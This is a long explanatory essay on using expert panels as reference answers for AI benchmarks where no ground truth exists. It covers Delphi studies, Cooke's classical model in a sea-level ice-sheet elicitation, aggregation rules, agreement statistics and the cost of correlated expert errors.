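# Expert panels as evaluation standards where no ground truth exists

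## What a panel can supply when there is no answer key

An expert panel is a group of specialists who each judge the same question, together with a rule for combining their judgments into one answer. Planners and regulators have relied on panels since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly for questions that no measurement could settle in time for a decision. People who test AI models have adopted them for a similar reason. In an ordinary test, the evaluator counts how many of the model's answers match the correct ones. Those correct answers are the *ground truth*, and they are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. But users ask AI models many questions for which nobody has a ground truth. The evaluator then has to score the model against a substitute, called a *reference answer*, which usually comes from experts and may be a single number or label, or a distribution of answers.

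No answer key exists for how far global sea level will have risen by 2100, whether a chatbot's reply to a patient with chest pain was cautious enough, or whether a rich country should admit more immigrants. The reason differs in each case, and it determines what a panel's answer can represent.

### Why the key is missing

The sea-level question has a correct answer, which tide gauges and satellites will eventually measure. Until then, there are only projections, and they are uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projects a rise of 0.68 meters above the 1995–2014 level in a higher-emissions scenario, with a likely range of 0.55 to 0.90 meters, according to *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene*. That projection covers only the processes that scientists can model with medium confidence. When the IPCC includes poorly understood processes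 and assumes still higher emissions, the 83rd percentile reaches 1.61 meters.

A panel can fill this gap with a probability distribution that represents what specialists currently know and how unsure they are. The distribution is still a forecast, and a model that differs from it may turn out to be closer to the truth. Most such forecasts will never be checked against an outcome, because experts usually answer for a given emissions scenario and the world will follow at most one of those.

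It is less clear what "correct" means for the medical reply. The patient's outcome is an unreliable test, because a patient can recover fully after a reckless reply. Clinical guidelines often don't cover borderline cases. The remaining standard is roughly "a reply that competent physicians would accept", and physicians differ. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, physicians mark whether a model's response meets a *rubric criterion*, a single statement about the response, such as that it advises emergency care. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases that two or more of them had graded. For criteria about hedging, meaning how a reply handles uncertainty, they disagreed in 19.2% of cases.

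When there is no answer key, a panel partly creates the standard it reports. If nearly all qualified physicians would accept a reply, that may be all it means for the reply to be cautious enough. But the panel can still be wrong, because physicians can all miss a drug interaction or share an outdated habit.

People who agreed on all the facts would still disagree about the immigration question, because they weigh the same consequences differently. Philosophers dispute whether such questions have correct answers, and nobody has a way to check one. A panel can instead report how views divide within a named group, or judge a narrower question about the model's conduct. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), experts judged whether AI answers on political topics were approximately neutral under a written set of rules. Those rules count a model as neutral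 if it argues one side at the user's request, but not if it refuses to. Many thoughtful people would draw that line elsewhere, and the paper doesn't claim that its definition is the only or best one. The panel's answers represent the consistent application of a rule that particular people chose, not a resolution of the underlying dispute.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

*Structured expert elicitation* means collecting and combining expert judgments by a procedure that the organizers fix and document beforehand. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) reserve the term for uncertain quantities that experts express as probability distributions, and they require a protocol to be in place before the work starts. Fixing the procedure beforehand also suits yes-or-no labels. It prevents an analyst from reading the answers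 and then, within limits, choosing the result by choosing how to combine them.

A poor choice of panelists makes a sea-level forecast worse, and on a value question the choice can come close to determining the answer. Soares and colleagues warn of motivational bias, where experts with a stake in an outcome overrate its chances, sometimes without any formal conflict of interest. Goldfarb and colleagues looked for people whose work regularly exposes their conclusions to challenge, gave candidates practice cases before admitting them, and tried to span the political range.

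The organizers must also decide whether panelists see each other's answers. In the Sheffield method, a facilitator questions each expert alone and then brings them together to discuss their differences. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's view. In the Delphi method, panelists see only an anonymous summary of the group's answers between rounds. In Cooke's classical method, panelists don't need to have any contact with each other.

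That choice is tied to the last one, how to combine the answers. According to Sahlin et al. (2024) in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the Sheffield method combines them by discussion, Cooke's by formula, and Delphi by a mixture of the two. Discussion lets a panelist who knows of a relevant study tell the rest, but it also lets a senior or confident panelist sway the others without better evidence, which is called herding. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, concluded that no single process is best in all circumstances.

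### Medians, pools and votes

Suppose five panelists give their best guesses for sea-level rise as 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 2.5 meters. The mean is 1.1 meters, higher than four of the five guesses. The *median*, the middle value when the guesses are sorted, is 0.8. If the last panelist had answered 25 meters, the mean would rise to 5.6 and the median would stay the same. Using the median therefore protects against typing errors and cranks, but it can also discount a panelist who has noticed something the others missed.

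When panelists give whole distributions, the usual formula is the *linear pool*, a weighted average of their probabilities:

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x), with weights that add up to 1.

If three experts put the chance of a rise above one meter at 10%, 20% and 60%, equal weights give a pooled chance of 30%. Cooke's method instead weights experts by their scores on calibration questions, which are questions from their field with known answers. Pooling also keeps disagreement visible. If one expert is nearly certain that the rise will stay below 0.8 meters and another is nearly certain that it will exceed 1.6, the pooled distribution has two peaks. Averaging their best guesses would give around 1.2 meters, which both consider almost impossible.

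*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared averaging experts' medians with taking the median of their equally weighted pool, using 49 panels whose questions had known answers. The average of the medians missed by a mean of about 1,472 times the true value, while the median of the pool missed by 3.8 times. Percentage errors become very large when the true value is near zero, so the exact ratio between these figures means little, but the pool's advantage is hard to dispute.

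For labels such as "met" and "not met", the simplest rule is *majority vote*. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is correct about 90% of the time. But the result doesn't record the margin, so a 3–2 split looks the same as 5–0. Majority vote also can't settle a disagreement between two graders, which is how many the median HealthBench case had in Borgohain and Mariathas's data.

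### Agreement and accuracy

Evaluators who cannot check a panel against the truth often report how well its members agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters when one label is common, because two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often coincide by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

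Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own overall rate of "yes" but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. The table gives two invented batches of 100 medical replies. Two physicians mark each reply as cautious enough or not, and both say "yes" equally often.

| Batch | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
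|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly acceptable replies | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Evenly mixed replies | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In the upper row, each physician says "yes" to 80 replies, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The physicians disagree on 20 replies in both batches, but kappa differs a lot. In a real case much like the upper row, Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort rubric criteria into types. Observed agreement was 0.80, chance agreement was 0.65, and kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was about 0.43.

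Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa, also handles several raters and more kinds of scale. Goldfarb and colleagues set a minimum alpha of 0.67 and reached 0.72 for neutrality. Their experts also flagged news sources under state control. Alpha for those flags was 0.93 on one set of items and 0.69 on another, where few sources were state-controlled. A single alpha or kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of labels.

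Neither statistic measures accuracy. Two raters with the same misconception agree perfectly. *NepPlural* (2026), a benchmark of Nepali comments about migration, contains a clear example. Language models assigned each of 300 comments to a persona, a type of speaker such as someone in favor of migrating. The models agreed with each other more than native speakers did. Against the adjudicated human labels they scored only 0.47 to 0.50 on macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false labels. The instructions had forced them to choose, and they confidently gave personas to 116 comments that, in the human judges' view, expressed none. On comments where both human annotators had seen a persona, the same labels scored 0.83 to 0.88. Someone who looked only at agreement among the models would have accepted the lot. (The human labels are themselves a reference answer,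 of course, so this is evidence of a large error by that standard rather than by the truth.)

Human experts have this problem too. Cooke studied 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten questions with known answers, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed. When he measured accuracy by whether experts' 90% ranges contained the true values, experts who agreed more with their colleagues tended to be more accurate in panels that were accurate overall, but less accurate in inaccurate panels. An evaluator without known answers can't tell which kind of panel they have.

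### What correlated errors cost

Adding panelists looks like an obvious remedy for error, and it works well if their errors are independent. Suppose each of n judgments equals the truth plus an error that averages zero, with variance s², and that the errors of any two panelists have correlation r. The variance of the sum contains n individual variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariance terms of rs². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides its variance by n²:

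Var(mean) = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[1/n + r(n − 1)/n]

When r = 0, this is s²/n, which approaches zero as the panel grows. When r is positive, it approaches rs² instead. One can think of each panelist's error as a part shared by the whole panel plus a part specific to that panelist. Averaging cancels the specific parts but leaves the shared part.

How many independent experts would do as well? Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out this equivalence in 1985, in an analysis that *Why Are Experts Correlated?* recounts. Setting the variance above equal to s²/m and solving for m gives

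m = n / [1 + r(n − 1)]

With r = 0.3, five experts are worth about 2.3 independent ones, and fifty are worth about 3.2. No panel, however large, is worth more than about 3.3.

The mean correlation between experts in Cooke's 40 panels was 0.39, so assuming 0.3 is not pessimistic. Cooke points out that scientists on a panel have similar training, read the same literature and often know each other. The 0.39 is only a rough guide, because he measured where the true value fell within each expert's distribution, while the formula uses raw errors. Taken at face value, it would make eleven experts equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

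The formula is optimistic in two respects. It assumes that errors average zero, so any bias shared by the whole field would add to the error it predicts. It also assumes that the variance is finite and well behaved. The percentage errors in Cooke's data included such extreme values that their averages never stabilized, and larger panels did not have smaller errors. And r is a correlation between errors, which nobody can compute without knowing the truth. Panelists may give similar answers because they know the same facts or because they make the same mistakes. The immigration question has no true answer, so responses to it can't be divided into truth and error, and adding panelists only gives a more precise picture of opinion in whatever group they came from.

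### Four tests for a standard

Agreement and panel size prove so little that defending a panel's answer as a standard requires other evidence. Four tests can provide it: whether the panel is accurate where anyone can check, whether a second panel reaches the same answer, whether outsiders can audit the record, and whether disagreement is reported honestly.

Accuracy usually has to be checked on questions other than the one of interest. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but the same experts can first answer calibration questions, whose answers can be checked. For some subjects, such questions are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists calibration against ground truth as an unresolved challenge and adds that groups of human experts diverge enough to leave the human baseline itself uncertain. In value disputes, calibration questions can test experts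 only on the factual premises.

Reproducibility is a stricter test than inter-rater agreement, because two raters who apply one rulebook may agree closely even if a second, equally qualified panel would have written a different one. Goldfarb and colleagues say they don't know whether another panel would have given materially different results. A successful repeat rules out chance in the selection of panelists, but not errors common to their profession, because a second panel from that profession will share them.

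Auditing a panel requires a record of its methods, and these records are usually poor. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that appraises treatments for the English health service. Expert opinion had informed 23 of them and supplied 173 parameters, but only four appraisals gave specific detail on the method, such as the questionnaire. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) provides a fuller record of how human annotators labeled 120 episodes of AI agents handling customers' requests. The annotators could not see any automated evaluator's verdict, and the study recorded each step that involved judgment, including the ones that failed. It also disclosed that one annotator worked at the same organization as the researchers but had no part in designing the method. In AI testing, full openness can make a test less reliable, because developers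 could tune models to published questions. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore publish their standards but keep their test questions private.

Reporting disagreement honestly mostly means keeping it in the results. Goldfarb and colleagues give each disputed item a single label and acknowledge that this removes ambiguity that may be meaningful. *GrowLoop* (2026), a method for evaluating conversation, requires its automated evaluator to match the expert raters where they are consistent, but only to fall within the range of reasonable human opinion where they differ because of taste or background. This is fairer than imposing a single answer, but it is also a much easier standard to meet, and only about half of the responses drew a unanimous verdict. A score under such a scheme means little without the share of cases judged by the looser standard.

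## The RAND Delphi studies

The RAND Corporation, a research institute founded after the Second World War to advise the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method. In its early years, RAND staff looked for the best way to combine horse-racing tipsters' predictions, which could be checked against race results. The first Delphi study collected estimates that could not be checked without a nuclear war. In work that RAND reported in 1951, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States.

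The seven experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers, given anonymously, ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. Further rounds of questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360.

The report stayed top secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the study in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and presented the method as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. The experts agreed far more at the end than at the start, but nobody could say whether 250 bombs was a better answer than 2,500. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, conceded that when an answer can't be confirmed, all one can report is that opinions converge.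 Military readers had to judge the study on other grounds. According to heise online, the Air Force, which had the long-range bombers, welcomed it, and the Navy rejected it.

### How a Delphi study runs

The organizers send each panelist a questionnaire and ask for numerical answers, such as the year by which some technology will exist. Panelists answer privately and never learn who gave which answer. According to Dalkey, answers are anonymous because the member who talks most tends to sway a committee, and psychologists had found no significant link between a person's influence on a group and their competence in its subject.

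The organizers then send panelists the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, and ask them to reconsider. In later rounds, panelists whose answers are far from the median must justify them. The organizers circulate a summary of these reasons, collect counterarguments and ask for new estimates. In this "controlled feedback," panelists communicate only through the organizers, who can filter out irrelevant talk. The median of the last round becomes the group's answer. Nobody has to agree with it, and Dalkey expected the final answers to differ, because demanding unanimity pressures people to compromise.

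Panelists still face some pressure, because anyone who doesn't want to write a justification can avoid it by moving their answer inside the range. In Dalkey's later experiments, far more people moved exactly to the nearest edge of the range than a general drift toward the median would explain.

The procedure has no natural stopping point. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. Fixing the number in advance is crude, but it prevents the organizers from stopping when they like the answer. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that answers draw closer together with each round, mostly between the first and the second. Extra rounds may not improve accuracy. In one RAND test, the second-round answers were better than those of the fourth and last round. Dalkey couldn't tell whether the participants were tired,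 since they did all the rounds for a set of questions in one afternoon, or had run out of useful information. Organizers can also stop once answers no longer change much. Under that rule, a panel can end in two stable camps, which does happen. Waiting for agreement instead would put pressure on one camp to give in.

By the 1970s, "Delphi" covered a wide range of procedures. In *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) defined it loosely as a way of structuring a group's communication so that the group can deal with a complex problem. Their book includes a "real-time" form, in which a computer compiles the answers without a wait between rounds, and Turoff's "policy Delphi", which draws out competing positions on an issue. Readers therefore learn very little about how a benchmark was made if they are told only that its authors "used a Delphi process".

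### Estimates and guidelines

Many Delphi studies today, especially in medicine, produce guidelines rather than estimates of a quantity. Panelists rate statements such as "patients with this symptom should have a scan within a day", see how the others rated them, and rate them again. The organizers accept a statement once a set share of the panel agrees, often 75%.

The 75% threshold is a convention with no particular basis in statistics or medicine, and its meaning depends on the size of the panel. If 60% of all qualified specialists support a statement, a randomly chosen panel of 12 would still reach 75% agreement about 23% of the time, but a panel of 40 would do so only about 3.5% of the time. These figures assume that panelists vote independently, which they no longer do after a round of feedback. The final percentage therefore partly measures how willing panelists were to change their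 votes.

An estimate can also be compared with a true value, while a recommendation may have none. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, considered this problem for value judgments, such as how much weight a company should give to each of its goals. He argued that if a group is really trying to find a correct answer, individual judgments should not be capricious, feedback should bring them closer together, and two similar groups should reach similar judgments. These are sensible minimum requirements, but meeting them doesn't establish that the answer is right. Dalkey also cited some evidence that people hardly converge when they are only saying how they feel about a question.

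This difference affects what a benchmark score means. A model that misses a Delphi estimate may have the facts wrong, but one that contradicts a statement accepted by 75% of a panel disagrees with a particular profession's recommendation, which the other 25% of the panel may also have rejected.

### The almanac experiments

To find out whether feedback improves accuracy, RAND needed questions with known answers. In 1968, Dalkey's team paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions that could be checked in an almanac, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 and how many women were in the Marines at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers, but they knew enough about related things to estimate them. Even so, their first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

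Most groups had between 11 and 30 members, and a typical session had 20 questions. Between rounds, the students saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers. The table shows how the group's median changed.

| Change in the group's median | Closer to the truth | Same | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| After feedback, main results | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| After rethinking without feedback, one group | 9 | 2 | 9 |
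| After rethinking without feedback, another group | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| After feedback, in a test with small-group discussion to follow | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After the discussion that followed | 9 | 3 | 8 |

In the main results, 64% of the 140 medians that changed moved toward the truth. Chance alone would rarely produce such a margin, and no group had more medians get worse than get better. But the errors shrank only a little, and Dalkey called the improvement "not particularly impressive". Many first-round medians were already close to the truth and had little room to improve. When the first median was very accurate, feedback on average made it worse.

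People may improve simply because they think again. In a test that Bernice Brown and Olaf Helmer reported in 1964, 23 people received feedback and a control group of 11 only reconsidered their answers. According to Dalkey, the control group was just as accurate. The two later groups that reconsidered without feedback did not improve, as the table shows, and he concluded that feedback mattered. The evidence is weaker than he suggested. When both groups received feedback in a third round, one improved on nine questions and got worse on five, but the other improved on six and got worse on six.

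The first comparison with face-to-face discussion used ten graduate students in two groups of five. On each of 20 questions, one group discussed the answer while the other filled in questionnaires. In the discussions, a randomly chosen leader listed what the group knew, the members worked out several ways to reach an estimate, and then they looked for a consensus. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the consensus on 7. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. Dalkey remarked in his 1967 paper that the discussion groups would have done better to write down anonymous guesses at the start and take the median, which is more damaging to the case for committees.

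The last two rows of the table come from 23 students. After feedback, they discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The discussion added almost nothing, improving nine medians and worsening eight.

The most favorable result for Delphi came from a doctoral dissertation by Robert Campbell, which Dalkey summarizes. Graduate students, some with business experience, forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups forecast 13 of them more accurately than groups that could use any method they liked, and two less accurately. Campbell then had the groups discuss a few of the indices face to face. The Delphi groups' answers got worse in seven of nine cases, but the other groups' answers improved in six of nine. Discussion may be more likely to worsen forecasts when people have already pooled their knowledge.

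*Group Judgment Technology*, a later report from a project that Dalkey led, gives a less favorable assessment. It describes Delphi's advantage over face-to-face groups as slight, and attributes larger gains to bigger groups, additional information and the use of panelists' ratings of their own competence.

### Why feedback moves the median

Feedback improves the median, which is surprising because the median shifts only if someone's answer crosses it. If everyone who revises moves toward the median without passing it, the answers bunch together and the median stays the same.

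Dalkey divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it, and found that the holdouts tended to be more accurate to begin with. His explanation of how this improves the group's answer is easier to follow with means. Suppose the true answer is 100, six holdouts average 110 and four swingers average 200, so the mean of all ten is 146. If the swingers move halfway to that mean, their average falls to 173 and the group's mean falls to about 135. The group has improved because its less accurate members moved toward the more accurate ones, although nobody learned anything about the subject.

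If the two averages are swapped, with the six holdouts at 200 and the four swingers at 110, the group starts at 164. The swingers again move halfway to the mean, and the group ends up at about 175, further from the truth. The answers converge just as much as in the first case, so an organizer who sees only the questionnaires can't tell the two cases apart. Convergence improves the answer if the holdouts know more, but on a real panel they might instead be the most senior, or have published the number they are defending.

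This mechanism alone can't explain why the whole group beat its holdouts on 94 questions in the first round but on 125 after feedback. Dalkey also found that, among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. He described a pull of the median and a much weaker pull of the truth. His data didn't show where the pull of the truth came from, but perhaps people with shaky answers knew their answers were shaky.

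In one experiment, students whose answers lay outside the interquartile range gave their reasons, and the group saw a summary. Surprisingly, the group's accuracy improved no more than that of a control group that saw only the numbers. But the students were sharing opinions about facts that none of them knew. Dalkey cautioned that hard information might have a different effect, and a cardiologist who points out a drug interaction is supplying that kind of information.

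### Sackman's attack

RAND, which had invented the Delphi method, published a long critique of it, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by the standards that psychologists set for questionnaires and experiments. He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until someone had established its scientific basis.

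Sackman complained of sloppy work: questions were vague, panelists gave snap answers to complicated issues, and nobody could say how the "experts" had qualified. In many cases, he wrote, experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable answers. These faults are common in surveys, and better organizers could correct them. His objection to the consensus itself is harder to answer. He thought it was a product of group suggestion, which the organizers manipulate by reporting the median back to panelists. Dalkey's finding that the median influences panelists more than the true answer does supports this objection. Sackman also argued that Delphi forecasts deserve suspicion unless their questions are tied to outcomes that can be verified independently.

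Peter Goldschmidt replied in 1975 that Sackman had confused the method with its poor applications. This is partly fair, since Sackman acknowledged that he had not surveyed all the applications or systematically compared Delphi with its competitors. Both omissions weaken his advice to abandon it. A planner who gives up Delphi still needs other people's judgment, and on Dalkey's evidence a committee meeting would be no better. It is also debatable whether standards for opinion questionnaires fit Delphi, which collects opinions to learn about a subject such as bombs or telephones rather than about the respondents.

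But anyone who defends the method by discounting bad studies can't then use good results from one version as evidence for all the others. Linstone and Turoff, who were sympathetic to Delphi, called it more of an art than a science, and their list of common pitfalls includes illusory expertise and overselling. An art may be useful to a planner, but it is harder to defend as the source of an answer key, because people who dispute the key need to know which procedure produced it and how that procedure has performed.

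### Rowe and Wright's count

Gene Rowe and George Wright gathered the experimental evidence in a 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. They counted twelve studies in which Delphi was more accurate than the simple average of a group's first answers, two in which it was less accurate, and two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured ways of running a group.

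The count favors Delphi, but it treats small and large gains alike, and RAND's main experiments show that a consistent gain can be small. For anyone building a benchmark, the comparison with first answers is the more important of the two. Averaging independent first answers takes little effort, so an extra round is worthwhile only if it improves on that average enough to justify the added work.

Most of the studies used students, and many used almanac questions, as RAND had, so feedback may work better or worse among specialists than the results suggest. Students guessing the number of telephones in Africa have little knowledge to share, so the experiments may understate what feedback can do for specialists who know different things. The laboratory versions were also simplified, often with nothing fed back except a median or an average. But the students had no reputation at stake and no theory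 to defend, which should have made the less accurate ones more willing to change their answers. And if specialists share an error, as the four economists on the seven-member bombing panel might have, feeding back the median moves everyone toward it. The almanac experiments can't show how accurate that panel was.

### What a benchmark builder may infer from convergence

Convergence shows that panelists were willing to move toward each other, but it is weak evidence that their answers became more accurate. In the first round of the RAND studies, questions with closely clustered answers tended to have smaller errors, but after feedback, the errors were larger than before for the same amount of spread. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much for the small gain in accuracy. A benchmark that reports only the final spread will therefore make its reference answers look more certain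 than they are.

The first-round spread is more informative, especially when combined with panelists' confidence. Dalkey asked students to rate their confidence in their answers, generally on a scale from 1 to 5. A group's average rating was a fairly good guide to which questions it got right, though individual ratings didn't reliably identify the more accurate students. When the average rating was 3 or more and the first answers lay closest together, the median was typically off by about 15%. When groups were equally confident but their answers were widely spread, the median was off by a factor of about 2.6 or more.

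Even the first-round spread can understate panelists' uncertainty. In two experiments, students gave a low, a middle and a high estimate instead of a single number. Dalkey added up the distributions these estimates implied, and the result was on average three times as wide as the spread of single guesses. A builder who wants to score a model against a distribution should therefore ask each panelist for a range, because the spread of best guesses leaves out each panelist's own uncertainty.

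Labels raise the same problem. Suppose twelve physicians judge whether a chatbot's reply was safe and split 7 to 5, then vote 11 to 1 after seeing the tally. The majority label is the same in both rounds, so the second vote adds only an appearance of certainty, and a model that agrees with the original five has not made an obvious mistake. But if the four physicians switched because a colleague pointed out a dangerous drug interaction, the evaluation's builder could look up that interaction, and it would be better evidence for the label than the eleven votes.

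## Cooke's classical model in the ice-sheet study

A Delphi organizer can't tell whether the panelists who keep their answers know more than the ones who change them. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the *classical model*, which tests panelists with calibration questions from their own field and weights their other answers by the results. The name comes from classical hypothesis testing, because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis that data can support or undermine.

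Cooke co-wrote a well-documented application of the model to sea level. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked glaciologists how much water the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets will add to the oceans. Computer models still represented some important processes poorly, and satellites had observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years.

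### The panel and its task

The organizers looked for active researchers, judging them by their publications over about five years and their part in large joint projects. They wanted a balance of age, gender and specialism, and avoided taking several people from one research group. In their experience, a panel needs at least about six experts and gains little from having more than 20. They invited 31 people and 22 took part, 13 at a workshop in Washington, DC, in January 2018 and nine at another near London a month later. The analysts dropped the answers of two experts who had misread the definitions, which left 20.

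For each of the three ice sheets, the experts estimated future changes in accumulation (new snow), runoff (meltwater) and discharge (ice flowing into the sea). They did so for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300 under two scenarios, with warming that levels off at 2°C or 5°C above preindustrial temperatures, which makes 72 quantities in total. The organizers specified temperatures rather than emissions so that the answers wouldn't also depend on opinions about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

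Experts gave three numbers for each quantity, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert whose 5th percentile is 10 mm thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is lower. The true value should therefore fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles nine times out of ten.

Cooke originally recommended interviewing experts one at a time, but at these workshops the experts discussed the questions together and then answered alone, which took six to eight hours. The next day they saw preliminary combined results and could revise their answers. Few did, so there was little of the late convergence seen in Delphi studies, but the discussion could still have introduced a shared error. The experts had also received a briefing note with sea-level estimates from an earlier panel, which could have anchored their own estimates.

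During the second workshop, the organizers realized that the 22 experts had read a technical term in two ways. Four had estimated all of the discharged Antarctic ice, while the others had counted only the part that raises sea level. The two amounts differ because some of the ice rests on ground below sea level, and seawater takes its place when it leaves. One of the four experts later received a large weight, so the analysts used an ice-sheet model to help correct that expert's Antarctic figures.

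### Choosing calibration questions

The panel also answered 16 calibration questions about glaciology, again giving three percentiles for each. The briefing note illustrated the format with a question from a 2013 study about the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009/2010, in kilograms per square meter. Few glaciologists would remember the figure, but they should know which values are plausible and how unsure to be. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives another example, from a panel on food-borne illness. American inspectors found *Salmonella* in 200 of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef they tested in 2016, and the experts had to estimate that number.

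Hanea and Nane (2021) say in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the best calibration questions concern the same subject as the target questions and have answers that nobody knows yet. Their example is a panel on childhood vaccination that meets in November and estimates figures due in an official report in December. Unpublished data about the past and predictions in a neighboring subject are the next best options. Past data from a neighboring subject are a last resort, but sometimes nothing else exists. For example, analysts studying a parasite that had only recently appeared in one species of oyster had to ask about other combinations of parasites and oysters.

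Hanea and Nane also want calibration questions to have exactly the same format as the target questions, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. Small counts are hard to express as percentiles. If an expert's best guess is that one of ten coral reefs will become diseased, the only lower whole number for the 5th percentile is zero, which would imply a 5% chance of fewer than zero diseased reefs. Anyone who helps write the calibration questions must also stay off the panel, which can be a real loss in a small field. In the ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best set of questions took longer than producing them.

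### Scoring the answers

The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins: below the 5th percentile, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th. If the expert judges uncertainty well, true values should fall into these bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s be the shares that actually fall into each bin over N calibration questions. The analyst calculates

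T = 2N · Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

where a bin with no true values contributes zero. T is zero when s equals p and grows as they diverge. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as T. In other words, it is roughly the chance that someone whose percentiles were right would do this badly or worse through bad luck.

Suppose expert A answers ten questions and the true values fall into the bins as (1, 4, 4, 1). Then

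T = 20 × [2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)] = 20 × (0.1386 − 0.0942) = 0.89

and statistical accuracy is about 0.83. Expert B is overconfident, with ranges so narrow that eight of the ten true values fall outside them, as (4, 1, 1, 4):

T = 20 × [2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45)] = 20 × (1.6636 − 0.3008) = 27.25

This gives a statistical accuracy of about 0.000005.

Expert A's ranges missed two of the ten true values, twice the rate they should have. Expert A's score of 0.83 is still the highest possible on ten questions, because the ideal result would put half a true value in each outer bin, which is impossible. An expert whose ranges caught all ten values, with five on each side of the median, would score 0.55. A longer test is stricter, and an expert with the same proportions as expert A on 100 questions would score 0.03.

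High scores also call for some caution. Cooke and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate expert's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The difference between 0.8 and 0.3 may therefore be luck, but a score of 0.000005 almost certainly isn't, provided the questions are independent.

The seed questions may not be independent. If half of them concern melting in different parts of Greenland during one unusually warm summer, a glaciologist who assumed a normal summer will be too low on all of them because of a single mistake. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that such dependence makes accurate experts look inaccurate. In three social-science panels, 18 to 21 questions provided about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although that estimate depends on how one models the dependence.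 If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions provides more information than about 15 independent ones.

Cooke (2016) says in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* that independence is something the client wants from an expert, not an assumption about how experts think. An expert who needs to see a few answers before widening their ranges is less useful than one who doesn't. But Calleo's objection seems right, because the warm summer would also catch out a glaciologist whose percentiles for each region were as good as the evidence allowed. Analysts can use the corrected scores Calleo proposes, or spread their questions over different years, places and processes.

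### Measuring information

An expert could achieve good statistical accuracy by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The second score, for information, is higher for narrower ranges. To calculate it for one question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. The *background measure* is usually a uniform distribution over this interval, which treats all values as equally likely. If experts think about a quantity in powers of ten, the analyst can use a distribution that is uniform on a logarithmic scale instead.

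The analyst then turns the expert's percentiles into a full distribution by spreading the 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% evenly within their bins. If rₖ is the fraction of the interval that bin k covers, the information in the answer is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

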